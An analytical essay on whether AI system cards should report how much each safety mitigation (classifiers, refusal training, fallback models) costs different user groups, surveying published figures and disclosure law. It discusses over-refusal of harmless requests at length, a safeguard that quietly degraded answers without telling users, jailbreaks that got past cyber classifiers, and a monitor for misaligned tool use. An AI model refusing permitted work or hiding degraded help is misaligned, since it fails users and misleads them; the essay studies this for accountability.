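# Should AI system cards report what each safety mitigation costs different groups of users?

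## What system cards, safety mitigations and subgroup cost curves are

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a document that an AI company publishes with a new model. It describes the tests the company ran before release, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. These safeguards, or safety mitigations, range from training the model to refuse dangerous requests to checking who may use it. They also interfere with some harmless work. For example, a student who asks how a toxin acts on nerve cells may be refused, or may get an answer from an older, weaker model. The open question is whether companies should publish how much each mitigation interferes with harmless work for each group of users, at more than one level of strictness.

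The cards are long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, runs to more than 200 pages. It covers catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, how the model handles harmful and harmless requests, its safety when it acts as an agent, its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend), its possible welfare and its capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, with some help from outside evaluators. Cards also change after publication. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, and by the end of that month it had corrected some health scores, clarified its account of the alignment tests and added appendices on related products.

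Some people read system cards closely, though few ordinary users get through 200 pages. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regularly reviews them by section number, as in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published two days after that model's release. Regulators have an interest too, since Anthropic ties its testing to a compliance framework for Californian and European rules. Even a passage deep in a card can have consequences. The card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, disclosed a safeguard against "frontier LLM development", the building of advanced language models. The system would detect such requests and make its help less effective without telling the user. The newsletter Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called this the damaging part of the safety story, and the software developer Simon Willison described a "huge outcry" over a policy "tucked away"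 in the card. Anthropic apologised and made the intervention visible to the user, but kept the restriction.

### The mitigations, in the order a request meets them

Some checks vet users before they can make any request. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and differ only in their safeguards. Anyone may use Fable, but direct access to Mythos requires vetting. Anthropic keeps this arrangement for version 5.2, with separate application routes for cybersecurity and the life sciences (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI's Daybreak, a comparable scheme for security professionals, has two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue lifts the automatic screening of security requests, and Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained for security work. Applicants verify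 their identity and sign legal attestations, and individual account holders also need a hardware security key.

OpenAI applies stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor gets the same limits. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk.

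Incoming requests first pass through input classifiers. A classifier is a smaller automated system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it flags. Anthropic's cyber screening has two stages. First, a probe, a lightweight detector that uses the numbers the model computes as it processes text, screens all traffic and escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the escalated traffic, and its result is combined with the probe's to decide whether to block. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the screening covers memory, search results, files and content from connected apps as well as the user's latest message, so text that a user never typed can trigger a block.

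A classifier can wrongly flag a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic tries to reduce both errors. The company writes a "constitution" for the classifier, a set of rules on which content to block and which to allow, then produces training data from those rules and retrains the classifier on that data.

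Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests, though. People who want dangerous help look for jailbreaks, unusual prompts that get past the safeguards, and no classifier catches them all. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that it believes are probably harmless, called the safety margin. With a wide margin, a jailbreak that fools the classifier only slightly will unlock something in this band, while the dangerous requests beyond it remain blocked. Anthropic chose a much wider margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. After Amazon researchers found a way round the cyber safeguards that June, it also trained a new classifier against their technique, and acknowledged that this would flag more harmless requests from programmers doing routine coding and debugging.

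A request that passes input screening reaches the model, which may still refuse it. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it comes mostly from refusal training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contrasts two kinds of training. The older kind taught the model either to help in full or to refuse outright, depending on whether policy allowed the prompt. This works for openly malicious requests but works badly in biology or security, where the same question can come from a defender or an attacker. The newer kind, "safe-completions", trains the model to judge the safety of its own answer, so that it can explain something in general terms and leave out the operational detail. Counting refusals would not capture the detail that users with harmless requests lose this way.

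Companies also steer a model with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. OpenAI notes that these instructions are easy to change but affect behaviour less than further training does. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with and without the system prompt from its consumer app. With the prompt, the model gave fewer harmful answers and refused slightly more harmless requests.

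Output classifiers check the answer as the model generates it and can cut it off partway. On a metered service, the user still pays for the text generated up to that point.

After a block, the user may get no answer, or the system may pass the request to a less capable model, which is called fallback. When Fable's classifiers flag a request about offensive cybersecurity, it goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Flagged requests about biology or about building language models go to Claude Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback. In Anthropic's apps, fallback happens by default and the user sees a notice. Developers who use the programming interface (API) have to set up fallback themselves; otherwise a flagged request stops. The fallback model has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

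These layers overlap, which makes it harder to measure how each one affects users. OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced security work, such as developing exploit chains. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the usual classifier screening and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes the screening. A version that OpenAI had trained to refuse less completed 95.0%. Removing the screening made almost no difference because the model itself still refused the requests, so someone who looked only at the classifiers would have concluded that they barely affected these users.

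### Refusal cost and capability cost

Refusal cost is the share of a group's harmless requests that a mitigation blocks or diverts. It counts both deliberate blocks and mistakes, because a user whose request fails would notice no difference between them. The term "false positives" does not always cover both, even within one company. In its post on redeploying Fable 5, Anthropic applies the term to harmless requests that its safety margin blocks by design. In the Fable 5.1 card, it describes false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block", which, read literally, excludes those requests. Under that narrower definition, a company could widen its safety margin without reporting more false positives.

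The refusal cost depends on how "harmless" is defined. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), low-risk dual use such as scanning public systems, and benign uses such as debugging. It intends to block penetration testing on Fable 5, even though it describes this as part of security professionals' daily work, because legitimate and criminal cases differ in who is asking and with what authority. Suppose a hundred authorised testers have all their requests refused. Their refusal cost is zero if "harmless" means "allowed by the company's policy", because none of their requests enters the calculation, but 100% if it means "would have done no harm". Any published rate therefore needs to come with the rule used to decide which requests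 counted.

Capability cost is the loss in answer quality or task success that a mitigation causes on harmless work. It can be large even when refusal cost is zero. The hidden safeguard in Fable 5, for example, refused nobody, but it would have given an honest researcher a worse answer than the model could produce, without any sign that the answer was worse. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who joked about "becoming a bit dumb" on the subject of AI.

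For fallback, the two kinds of cost fit together in a simple formula:

cost = share of harmless requests diverted × (quality of the full model − quality of the fallback model)

Suppose a classifier diverts 4% of a group's harmless requests to a fallback model, which succeeds on 60% of them, while the full model would succeed on 80%. The group's task success rate falls by 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 percentage points. If the system refused those requests outright, none would succeed and the loss would be 3.2 points. In a passage that Interconnects quotes, Anthropic likewise calls an answer from Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

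The formula's quality terms must compare both models on the diverted requests, because an average over all tasks can misstate the gap between them. If the classifier mostly diverts everyday health questions, the older model may answer them about as well, and the true cost is close to zero. If it diverts hard problems in molecular design, the gap could be much wider than on any general benchmark. After Claude's apps switch models, the conversation also stays on the weaker one until the user switches back, so a single flag can degrade an afternoon's work, and a count of flagged requests would understate the share diverted.

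### From one rate to a curve

Most mitigations can be made stricter or looser. If *t* is the strictness of one mitigation and *g* is a group of users, the subgroup cost curve plots C(*g*, *t*), the refusal or capability cost to group *g* at strictness *t*. The curve needs to be read alongside coverage at the same *t*, which is the share of harmful requests the mitigation catches (Anthropic's card calls this "recall"), because cost alone doesn't show how much protection the mitigation provides. This is a working definition, not an established one. It differs from the older "cost curves" of machine learning, in which Chris Drummond and Robert Holte plotted a classifier's expected cost against how common each class is and how costly each kind of error is.

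An example with invented numbers shows why someone might want the curve. Group A sends 90% of the harmless requests and group B sends 10%. The company can run its classifier at a loose or strict setting.

| | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 95% | 99% |
| A's harmless requests blocked | 0.5% | 1% |
| B's harmless requests blocked | 1% | 6% |
| Pooled figure | 0.55% | 1.5% |

The pooled figure is the average across groups, weighted by each group's share of requests: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 at the loose setting, and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 at the strict one. It rises by less than one percentage point, while the share of harmful requests that get through falls from 5% to 1%. The strict setting therefore looks like a good trade on the pooled figure, even though group B's own figure rises by five points.

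Out of a million harmless requests, the loose setting blocks 5,500 and the strict setting blocks 15,000. B sends a tenth of the requests, but its share of the blocks rises from 18% to 40%. The strict setting's pooled rate of 1.5% would be the same if each group had 1.5% of its requests blocked, or if A had none blocked and B had 15%.

The strict setting may still be justified. Suppose the same traffic contains 1,000 harmful requests. The strict setting catches 40 more of them but also blocks 9,500 more harmless ones, about 240 for each extra catch. That trade-off is well worth making if the harmful requests are attempts to build a biological weapon, but absurd if they are attempts to get the model to write crude jokes. The curve can't settle that judgement, but it does show that more than half of the additional harmless requests blocked would be B's.

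A card that reports a single rate gives only one point on a cost curve. For example, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of early Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. This is one point on the pooled curve, for all the fallback safeguards combined at their launch-day strictness. It only approximates refusal cost, because it counts all sessions, harmful or not. The "Safety Pareto" chart in the GPT-6 Astra card is closer in form to a cost curve, since it plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. But it compares successive models rather than different settings of a single mitigation.

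The meaning of *t* depends on the mitigation. For a classifier, *t* is usually the score above which it blocks, and a company widens the safety margin by lowering that threshold. Refusal training generally has no such threshold, so a company would have to compare several trained versions of the model, or several system prompts.

A company can reduce wrong blocks by loosening a classifier or by improving it. Loosening it moves the company along its existing curve, with fewer wrong blocks but lower coverage. If the company instead retrains the classifier to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones more accurately, it gets a new and better curve, with fewer wrong blocks at the same coverage. Anthropic presents its August 2026 change to Fable 5's biology classifier mainly as an improvement of the second kind, and it makes a similar case for Fable 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger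 bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, with safeguards that the company calls equally robust. Because a fall in blocks could come from either a better classifier or a looser one, readers need coverage figures from before and after the change to tell which.

### What "subgroup" can mean

The letter *g* hides at least five different things, and evidence about one of them often gets passed off as evidence about another.

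A subgroup can be defined by a trait of the user, such as age, nationality or profession. Most people have these traits in mind when they talk about unequal treatment, but they are also what a company tends to know least about. For example, in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Age is a partial exception. OpenAI included dedicated tests for under-18s for the first time in an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6.

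Language and dialect are visible in the text, so a company can study them without knowing anything about the writer. Anthropic runs its tests of harmful and harmless requests in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. But language is a poor proxy for identity, because many people write to chatbots in English and speak another language at home, and the same person may use a dialect with friends and the standard form at work.

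A request can also be about a group the user doesn't belong to. A teacher who asks how to support a gay pupil, for example, may well be straight. If a model refuses too many questions that mention gay teenagers, that is a fault, and gay users may run into it more often than others do. But a test built from such questions measures refusals by topic, not how often the model refuses gay users across everything they ask.

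Anthropic's classifiers sort requests by field, such as biology or cybersecurity, and the field determines which fallback model answers. A request's field overlaps with the user's profession but doesn't always match it, since virologists also ask for help with spreadsheets and worried parents also ask about viruses.

The last way to group users is by product or access level, such as app or API, Fable or Mythos, and with or without Daybreak approval. Companies know this grouping exactly because they assign it. Its effects can also be mistaken for the effects of any of the other groupings. Suppose users in one country mostly reach a model through a local firm's app, which runs on the API with no fallback set up, while users elsewhere have Anthropic's own apps. The first country's users would have more requests end without an answer, and in a table by language that would look like a bias against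 their language, even if the classifier treated every language the same.

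## What labs now publish about the costs of their mitigations

AI companies already publish a fair amount about what their safeguards cost users, but the figures are spread over system cards, benchmark tables and product announcements, and each covers a different part of the cost. None of the figures described below shows what one mitigation costs different groups of users at several levels of strictness, though a few come closer than one might expect. Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures.

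### Refusals of harmless requests

In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports a direct test of over-refusal, using prompts that touch on sensitive subjects but that the model ought to answer. The prompts cover 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. A second set covers the same areas and languages with requests that the model ought to decline. Anthropic ran both sets on Fable 5.1 and several older models, first through the API without a system prompt, and again with the system prompt from claude.ai, its consumer app.

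| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, without → with system prompt | Harmless requests refused, without → with system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% → 99.53% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% → 99.54% | 0.01% → 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% |

Each row gives two points on a pooled trade-off curve between harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests for one mitigation, the system prompt, though Anthropic doesn't present it this way. On Fable 5.1, the prompt cuts harmful answers from 5.33% of harmful requests to 0.47%, but the model then refuses about one harmless request in 300. The trade-off is worse on Sonnet 5, where harmful answers fall by about 2.5 percentage points and refusals of harmless requests rise by almost one percentage point.

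Harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones in real traffic, so even a mitigation with a good trade-off can block many more harmless requests than harmful answers. If one in every thousand requests on these subjects were harmful, Fable 5.1's system prompt would stop about 49 harmful answers per million requests and cause about 3,400 refusals of harmless requests.

The over-refusal rate also leaves out useful help that users may lose on requests classed as harmful. Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 handled harmful requests less safely than Opus 5, and Anthropic attributes most of the gap to questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. Graders marked many such answers as failures because of their procedural detail, even when the answers discouraged drug use. The system prompt largely removes this pattern,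 which counts as a gain in safety. A needle exchange worker might well consider it a loss, but it can't appear as one in the results because Anthropic had already classed the request as harmful.

The 0.34% is an average over all seven languages and all 16 policy areas. If the languages have equal numbers of prompts, the same average could come from a rate of 0.34% in every language, or from no refusals in six languages and a rate of 2.38% (7 × 0.34%) in the seventh. Seven languages and 16 areas make 112 combinations, and if these also have equal numbers of prompts and every refusal fell in one of them, the model would be refusing 38% of the harmless requests there. That extreme case is unlikely, but Anthropic's margin of error of ±0.06 points doesn't rule it out, because it describes how precisely the test measured the average, not how much the languages differ.

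The 0% on the API is more informative. If the model refused none of the prompts, it refused none in Hindi or Korean, so any difference between languages in this test must come from how the model responds to the system prompt, at least as far as this set of prompts can show.

Anthropic does report three subjects separately. With the system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused 0.17% of harmless requests about child safety, 0.45% of those about suicide and self-harm, and none of those about eating disorders. The margins of error on the first two are nearly as large as the rates, so the test provides little evidence that the subjects differ. The eating-disorder result is the most encouraging, because the system prompt raised the share of risky requests handled safely from 95.69% to 99.43% without causing any measured refusals of harmless ones. All three refusal rates combine the seven languages.

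A larger omission affects every number in the table, because Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production, including the classifiers. The 0.34% therefore measures only how often the model itself refuses when it follows Anthropic's system prompt. It doesn't count a nurse whose question about a pathogen triggers the biology classifier and goes to an older model. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers with a wide safety margin, so for that model the test may leave out most of the burden that refusals place on users.

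Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic also reports about 4,100 simulated investigations in which other AI models test the model and rate its behaviour for dozens of faults, including refusing requests that are unlikely to cause harm. The company concludes that the new model is about as cooperative as its recent predecessors. The ratings go up to 10 and combine how often a fault occurs with how serious it is, so nobody can work out from them what share of requests the model wrongly refuses.

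### Wrong blocks in cybersecurity

Anthropic does report the classifiers' downside for users in the card's cyber section, where it compares how often the safeguards on different models block particular kinds of security work. For this comparison, the company used two samples of real traffic instead of writing test prompts.

The first concerns the search for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. Anthropic took conversations about this work from traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out and had a language model grade them, using a privacy-preserving aggregation method. It then distinguished searching source code, the human-readable form of a program, from searching compiled binaries, the form in which programs reach customers. Fable 5.1 is meant to allow source code searches, which mostly help defenders, who usually have the code, and to block binary searches, which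 more often help attackers, who usually don't have it.

For the second sample, Anthropic took a general mix of security-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. It used a language model to identify the sessions that were purely defensive, such as fixing a known flaw or responding to a break-in. Anthropic then measured how many of those sessions each newer model's safeguards would block.

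Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive work than Fable 5, both in searching source code for flaws and in defensive coding. It also blocks slightly fewer source-code searches than Opus 5 did at its launch, though Anthropic says the difference is probably noise. But it still blocks more defensive coding than Opus 5 does. People who look for flaws and people who repair them would therefore reach different conclusions about which model blocks more of their work, and a single rate for "cybersecurity" would have hidden this difference.

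Anthropic charts wrongly blocked searches beside correctly blocked ones, which makes the chart easier to interpret. Sonnet 5's safeguards, for instance, don't catch all of the binary searches that Anthropic wants to stop. If they also block fewer defenders, that may be partly because they block less overall.

These samples have weaknesses. The defensive sessions come from people using Opus models, and Fable's users may bring it harder or longer jobs. Users whom earlier classifiers had already driven away would not appear in the traffic. The restriction to "purely defensive" sessions probably also makes the result look better than it is. A security engineer who spends an hour patching a program and five minutes proving that the flaw was exploitable has a mixed session. A classifier is likely to stop such a session, and the grader may have left it out.

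Anthropic's policy also determines which blocks count as mistakes. The company accepts that some people have innocent reasons to search a binary. A researcher might, for example, be examining an old device whose maker has gone out of business. Anthropic blocks these users anyway and counts those blocks as successes in its chart. They are in the same position as the authorised penetration testers discussed earlier.

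### The same model with and without its safeguards

Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, any real difference between their scores on a test shows how much Fable's additional safeguards reduce its performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult computing tasks in areas such as physics simulation, computational biology and formal proof, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Anthropic, in a footnote, attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards, although the tasks have nothing to do with cyberattacks.

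The 5.1-point gap is uncertain because each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to ten points. That range is probably too wide, since both versions attempted the same tasks and some of the error should cancel out. The previous generation had a gap in the same direction, 45% against 42%.

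If the 5.1-point gap is taken at face value, the safeguards must also have affected at least 5.1% of the runs, because the difference in quality in the fallback formula can't exceed 100 points. The share is much higher under a more realistic assumption. If the full model would have succeeded on 61% of the diverted runs and the fallback model succeeded on 40% (an invented number), the safeguards diverted 5.1 / 21, or about a quarter of all runs. A long task gives a classifier many chances to fire, so a programmer who gives the model an afternoon's work could encounter the safeguards far more often than someone who asks it a question.

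Anthropic released version 5.2 in November, and its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a similar pair of scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, a related set of scientific tasks, with 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. Standard errors on this benchmark were around four points for earlier models, so the gap is too small to distinguish from zero. It also doesn't show that the safeguards reduce performance less than they did in 5.1, because the 5.1 scores came from a different test.

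In the same table, Anthropic gives most scores with safeguards on, which is how customers use the model. For two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test, however, it gives only Mythos 5.2's scores. The table therefore has no score for the public model in the subjects where Fable's safeguards have the most effect and where a security engineer or a biologist would most want one.

The 5.1 card explains the cyber half of this. The classifiers fired so consistently on every cyber test that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like its fallback model, Opus 4.8, so Anthropic did not report separate results. We can still estimate how much an authorised tester loses. On a test of writing exploits for an old version of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98.0% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Opus 4.8 is the predecessor of Opus 5, so if it does no better, a tester who uses Fable instead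 of Mythos loses at least 45 points. That is roughly nine times the loss in Anthropic's headline table, and it falls on people who do this work with permission, though most people would regard it as the whole purpose of the safeguard.

Fallback also affects how well the model behaves. When Anthropic repeated part of its behavioural audit, about 720 investigations per model, with the classifiers and fallback switched on, several measures of good behaviour got slightly worse, because the older model that takes over is less well aligned than the one it replaces. The company notes that the older model is also less able to give dangerous help, so the safeguard still works. But a harmless user who is diverted gets a model that is weaker and slightly less well behaved.

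### Fable 5 and the order of its disclosures

Anthropic reported in Fable 5's launch announcement that its conservatively tuned safeguards triggered a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It also acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. This was candid for a launch post, and it gave customers an absolute rate to compare with their own experience.

The reported rate is an average, though, so the rate for a particular group could be much higher. Suppose life scientists account for 2% of sessions. If the safeguards triggered in all of their sessions and in 3% of everybody else's, the overall rate would still be 4.9%. Customers also couldn't tell from the overall rate which safeguard had triggered. When Fable 5 returned in July after its suspension, many users thought the company had made the model worse. According to paddo, it took an outside benchmarking firm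 to show that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic disclosed its hidden safeguard on AI development differently. In the original card, it said the safeguard covered work such as pipelines for training language models, infrastructure for spreading that training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. The company argued that a technical limit was also needed, because a contractual ban alone would give an advantage to those most willing to break it.

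Anthropic thus disclosed that the mitigation existed but hid from users when it affected their requests, which matters for measurement as well as trust. Users who are notified of a fallback can count the notices, compare counts with colleagues and complain about mistaken ones, but only the company can estimate how many harmless requests a hidden limit degrades.

After the reversal described earlier, Anthropic also revised the card, which it had published on June 9. In a changelog entry dated June 11, Anthropic wrote that a previous version had described the initial form of the safeguard and that the relevant section now describes fallback to an Opus model. It had also removed a footnote about how models behaved under the initial safeguard. Users could now count how often the restriction affected them, whereas before it had reduced quality by an unknown amount.

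In August, Anthropic updated another safeguard, Fable 5's biology classifier. In the company's own tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Anthropic expected the biggest difference in everyday questions, such as what a lab result means or what causes a symptom, and in biology education.

An 85% cut in fallbacks is good news for those users, but it doesn't show how many harmless requests still trigger one. If 20 in every thousand harmless biology requests triggered a fallback before the update, three still do; if 200 did, 30 still do. The cut may also differ between groups. People who ask about cholesterol may now never see a fallback, while virologists, whose ordinary questions look much more like the dangerous ones, may see nearly as many as before. The average cut could still be 85% if people who ask about cholesterol greatly outnumber virologists.

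Relative figures can't be combined over time either. The August figure concerns biology on Fable 5, while the later claim that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 concerns blocks in general. A customer who has followed every announcement since June knows that the safeguards have become less intrusive several times, but still can't work out how often they intervene now.

Anthropic's progress has also been mixed. In its September card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while it worked on the classifiers' false positives. The model itself had become more permissive. In tests without the production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, and it also refused malicious ones least often. A security engineer would need to know about both changes,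 because a stricter classifier can block requests that the more permissive model would have answered.

### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI has measured over-refusal for years. In its card for o1, a December 2024 model, it reported a score called "not_overrefuse", the share of harmless prompts that the model answered. The "Safety Pareto" chart in its GPT-6 Astra card, described earlier, helps readers check whether a new model became safer only by refusing more, but it doesn't separate the effects of refusal training, classifiers and account restrictions.

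OpenAI came closer to separating the effects of its safety layers in the figures given earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol on advanced security work. These are absolute rates for one kind of work, with the layers changed one at a time, so they show which layer caused the cost. Of the published figures discussed here, they are the best model for what a fuller disclosure might contain. OpenAI may have published them because it had a product to offer the group they cover.

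For Astra, OpenAI added a system that monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools in the company's external products. OpenAI's safety overview mentions a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. The company bears that cost first, but users may also be affected. OpenAI says the monitoring can stop activity that appears to be unauthorised, so a false alarm could interrupt legitimate work. Security professionals also had to wait, because OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers first and to others later through Daybreak Blue. Refusal rates don't include delays caused by access checks, because people without access can't make requests for the model to refuse.

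To measure how Astra's stricter treatment of users flagged as potentially high-risk affects harmless people, one would need to know how many of them OpenAI flags by mistake and how much more often the model then refuses their requests. Suppose OpenAI wrongly flags 1% of harmless users, and the model refuses 30% of their harmless requests instead of 2%. If the flagged users send as many requests as anyone else, the refusal rate across all harmless users rises by 0.01 × 28 = 0.28 percentage points. Almost nobody would notice that increase in a system card, yet the flagged users would find the product close to unusable for some of their work.

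OpenAI has studied whether ChatGPT treats people differently according to their names. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at the company gave the model the same requests under names that suggest different genders or ethnic backgrounds, and used another language model to look for stereotyped differences between the answers. This is closer to testing for unequal treatment in the ordinary sense than most tests in system cards are, because a name is a trait of the user, not a topic of the request. The study compared the content of answers, but it did not switch a mitigation on and off to see whether one set of names lost more than another. With that addition, the same method would measure a subgroup refusal cost.

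Google DeepMind prefers to report the change between models rather than each model's rate. Its November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro compares the model with Gemini 2.5 Pro on several automated safety tests, including one for unjustified refusals, and gives only the difference between the two. Existing customers can learn from this whether the new model is likely to annoy them more or less than the old one, but not how much either will annoy them. A drop of two percentage points could take a model from 3% to 1%, which removes most of its unjustified refusals, or from 40% to 38%, which removes very few of them.

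Anthropic's practice is better on this point. When it revises its tests, it reruns the older models and reports all the models' absolute rates side by side, so readers can see the starting rates and calculate the change.

xAI's card for Grok 4.1, also from November 2025, has figures for the filters that screen requests about biological and chemical weapons. They are false negative rates, which measure how many dangerous requests slip past. For someone worried about weapons that is the right number to ask for. By itself it rewards a filter for being too strict, because a filter that blocked every mention of chemistry would have a perfect score. The Google and xAI cards both predate Gemini 4, so they are evidence of how the two companies have reported and not of how their current models behave.

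| Published figure | Mitigation it covers | Groups shown | Settings compared | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: harmless requests, Fable 5.1 | System prompt | Three subjects; languages pooled | Two, with and without | Absolute |
| Anthropic: defensive security work, Fable 5.1 | Cyber safeguards | Type of work | One for each model | Block rates, in charts |
| Anthropic: Terminal-Bench, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Fable's extra safeguards | None | Two, Fable's and Mythos's | Absolute |
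| Anthropic: Fable 5 sessions with fallback | All fallback safeguards together | None | One | Upper limit, under 5% |
| Anthropic: biology fallbacks, Fable 5 | Biology classifier | None; products pooled | Two, before and after the update | Relative, down about 85% |
| OpenAI: advanced security requests | Screening and refusal training, separately | One type of work | Three | Absolute |
| Google: unjustified refusals, Gemini 3 Pro | The model as a whole | None | One for each model | Change only |
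| xAI: weapons filters, Grok 4.1 | Input filters | Biology and chemistry | With and without attempts at evasion | Missed harmful requests, not wrong blocks |

### Why bias and language scores don't fill the gap

Most system cards contain other numbers about groups, but these don't measure how each mitigation affects those groups. The Fable 5.1 card, for example, has results from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering and from two multilingual exams.

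The bias benchmark consists of short stories followed by multiple-choice questions. For example, a story might describe an older and a younger job applicant, and the question might be which of them was bad with computers. If the story doesn't make this clear, the right answer is that there isn't enough information, and a model that picks the older applicant has relied on a stereotype. Other versions of the story include the answer, and the model should give it even if it matches the stereotype.

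A model can do well on all of this and still refuse far too many questions from older people, because the stories specify the ages of their characters but the test includes no information about the person asking. The second kind of question does detect one form of excessive caution, since an overcautious model may say it can't determine an answer that the story gives. But the score can't show whether a safeguard caused the caution unless someone reruns the test without that safeguard.

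The multilingual exams have a similar problem. GMMLU is a general-knowledge exam translated into many languages, and MILU tests knowledge in Indian languages. Models often score lower in languages with less text to learn from, even without safeguards. Suppose a model scores 92% in English and 86% in Hindi with all its safeguards off, and 91% and 80% with them on. A card that gave only the scores with safeguards on would show Hindi speakers 11 points behind. The safeguards would account for five of those points, because they lowered the Hindi score by six points and the English score by one. A card that gave only the scores with safeguards off would show a six-point gap, none of it due to the safeguards, and would omit the extra harm they do.

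Exam questions are also unlikely to set off many safeguards. A question about the capital of Peru doesn't show how a classifier treats a Hindi speaker who asks about a medicine overdose. Anthropic's harmless-request test is much better suited to measuring this. It uses sensitive questions and compares the model with and without a system prompt. It also covers seven languages, so the company must already have the results needed to calculate a refusal rate for each one.

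## What the law requires labs to disclose

None of the laws compared here requires AI companies to publish refusal rates by language or any other user group. Two sets of European rules come closest. The rules for high-risk AI systems require some results by group, but they don't cover an ordinary chatbot. Those for online platforms require them to publish error rates by language, but these rates cover the removal of users' posts, not a model's refusals.

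| Law or code | Public? | Each mitigation? | Costs as well as risks? | By group? | More than one setting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | No, except a summary of training content | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | No | Partly, through accounts of testing and training | No | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice, Model Report | Summary only, where safety requires it | Yes, as a description | No | No | Yes, for risk only |
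| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No; business users and authorities see it | Partly, through decisions on trade-offs | Partly, through accuracy | Yes, "when appropriate" | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes | Partly, by the purpose of the automated tool | Yes, as error rates | Largest platforms, by official EU language | No |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | In general terms | No | No | No |

### What the makers of general-purpose models must document

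The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. Fable 5.1 is a model, while the Claude app, with its system prompt and classifiers, is a system built on one. Article 53, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation that includes its evaluation results. The provider must show this documentation on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must also give some information to companies that build products on the model, but it only has to publish a summary of its training content. Users would have no right to see the documentation even if it fully recorded how much each safety mitigation disadvantages different groups of them.

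The technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires is unlikely to show how safety mitigations affect different groups of users. Annex XI to the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture, training data, computing resources and energy use, but not refusals. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies may sign as a way of showing compliance, turns that list into a *Model Documentation Form*. On the form, companies must report the energy used in training to two significant figures and the maximum size of each kind of input, but there is no field for refusals, safety mitigations or results by group. The one field on bias concerns the training data.

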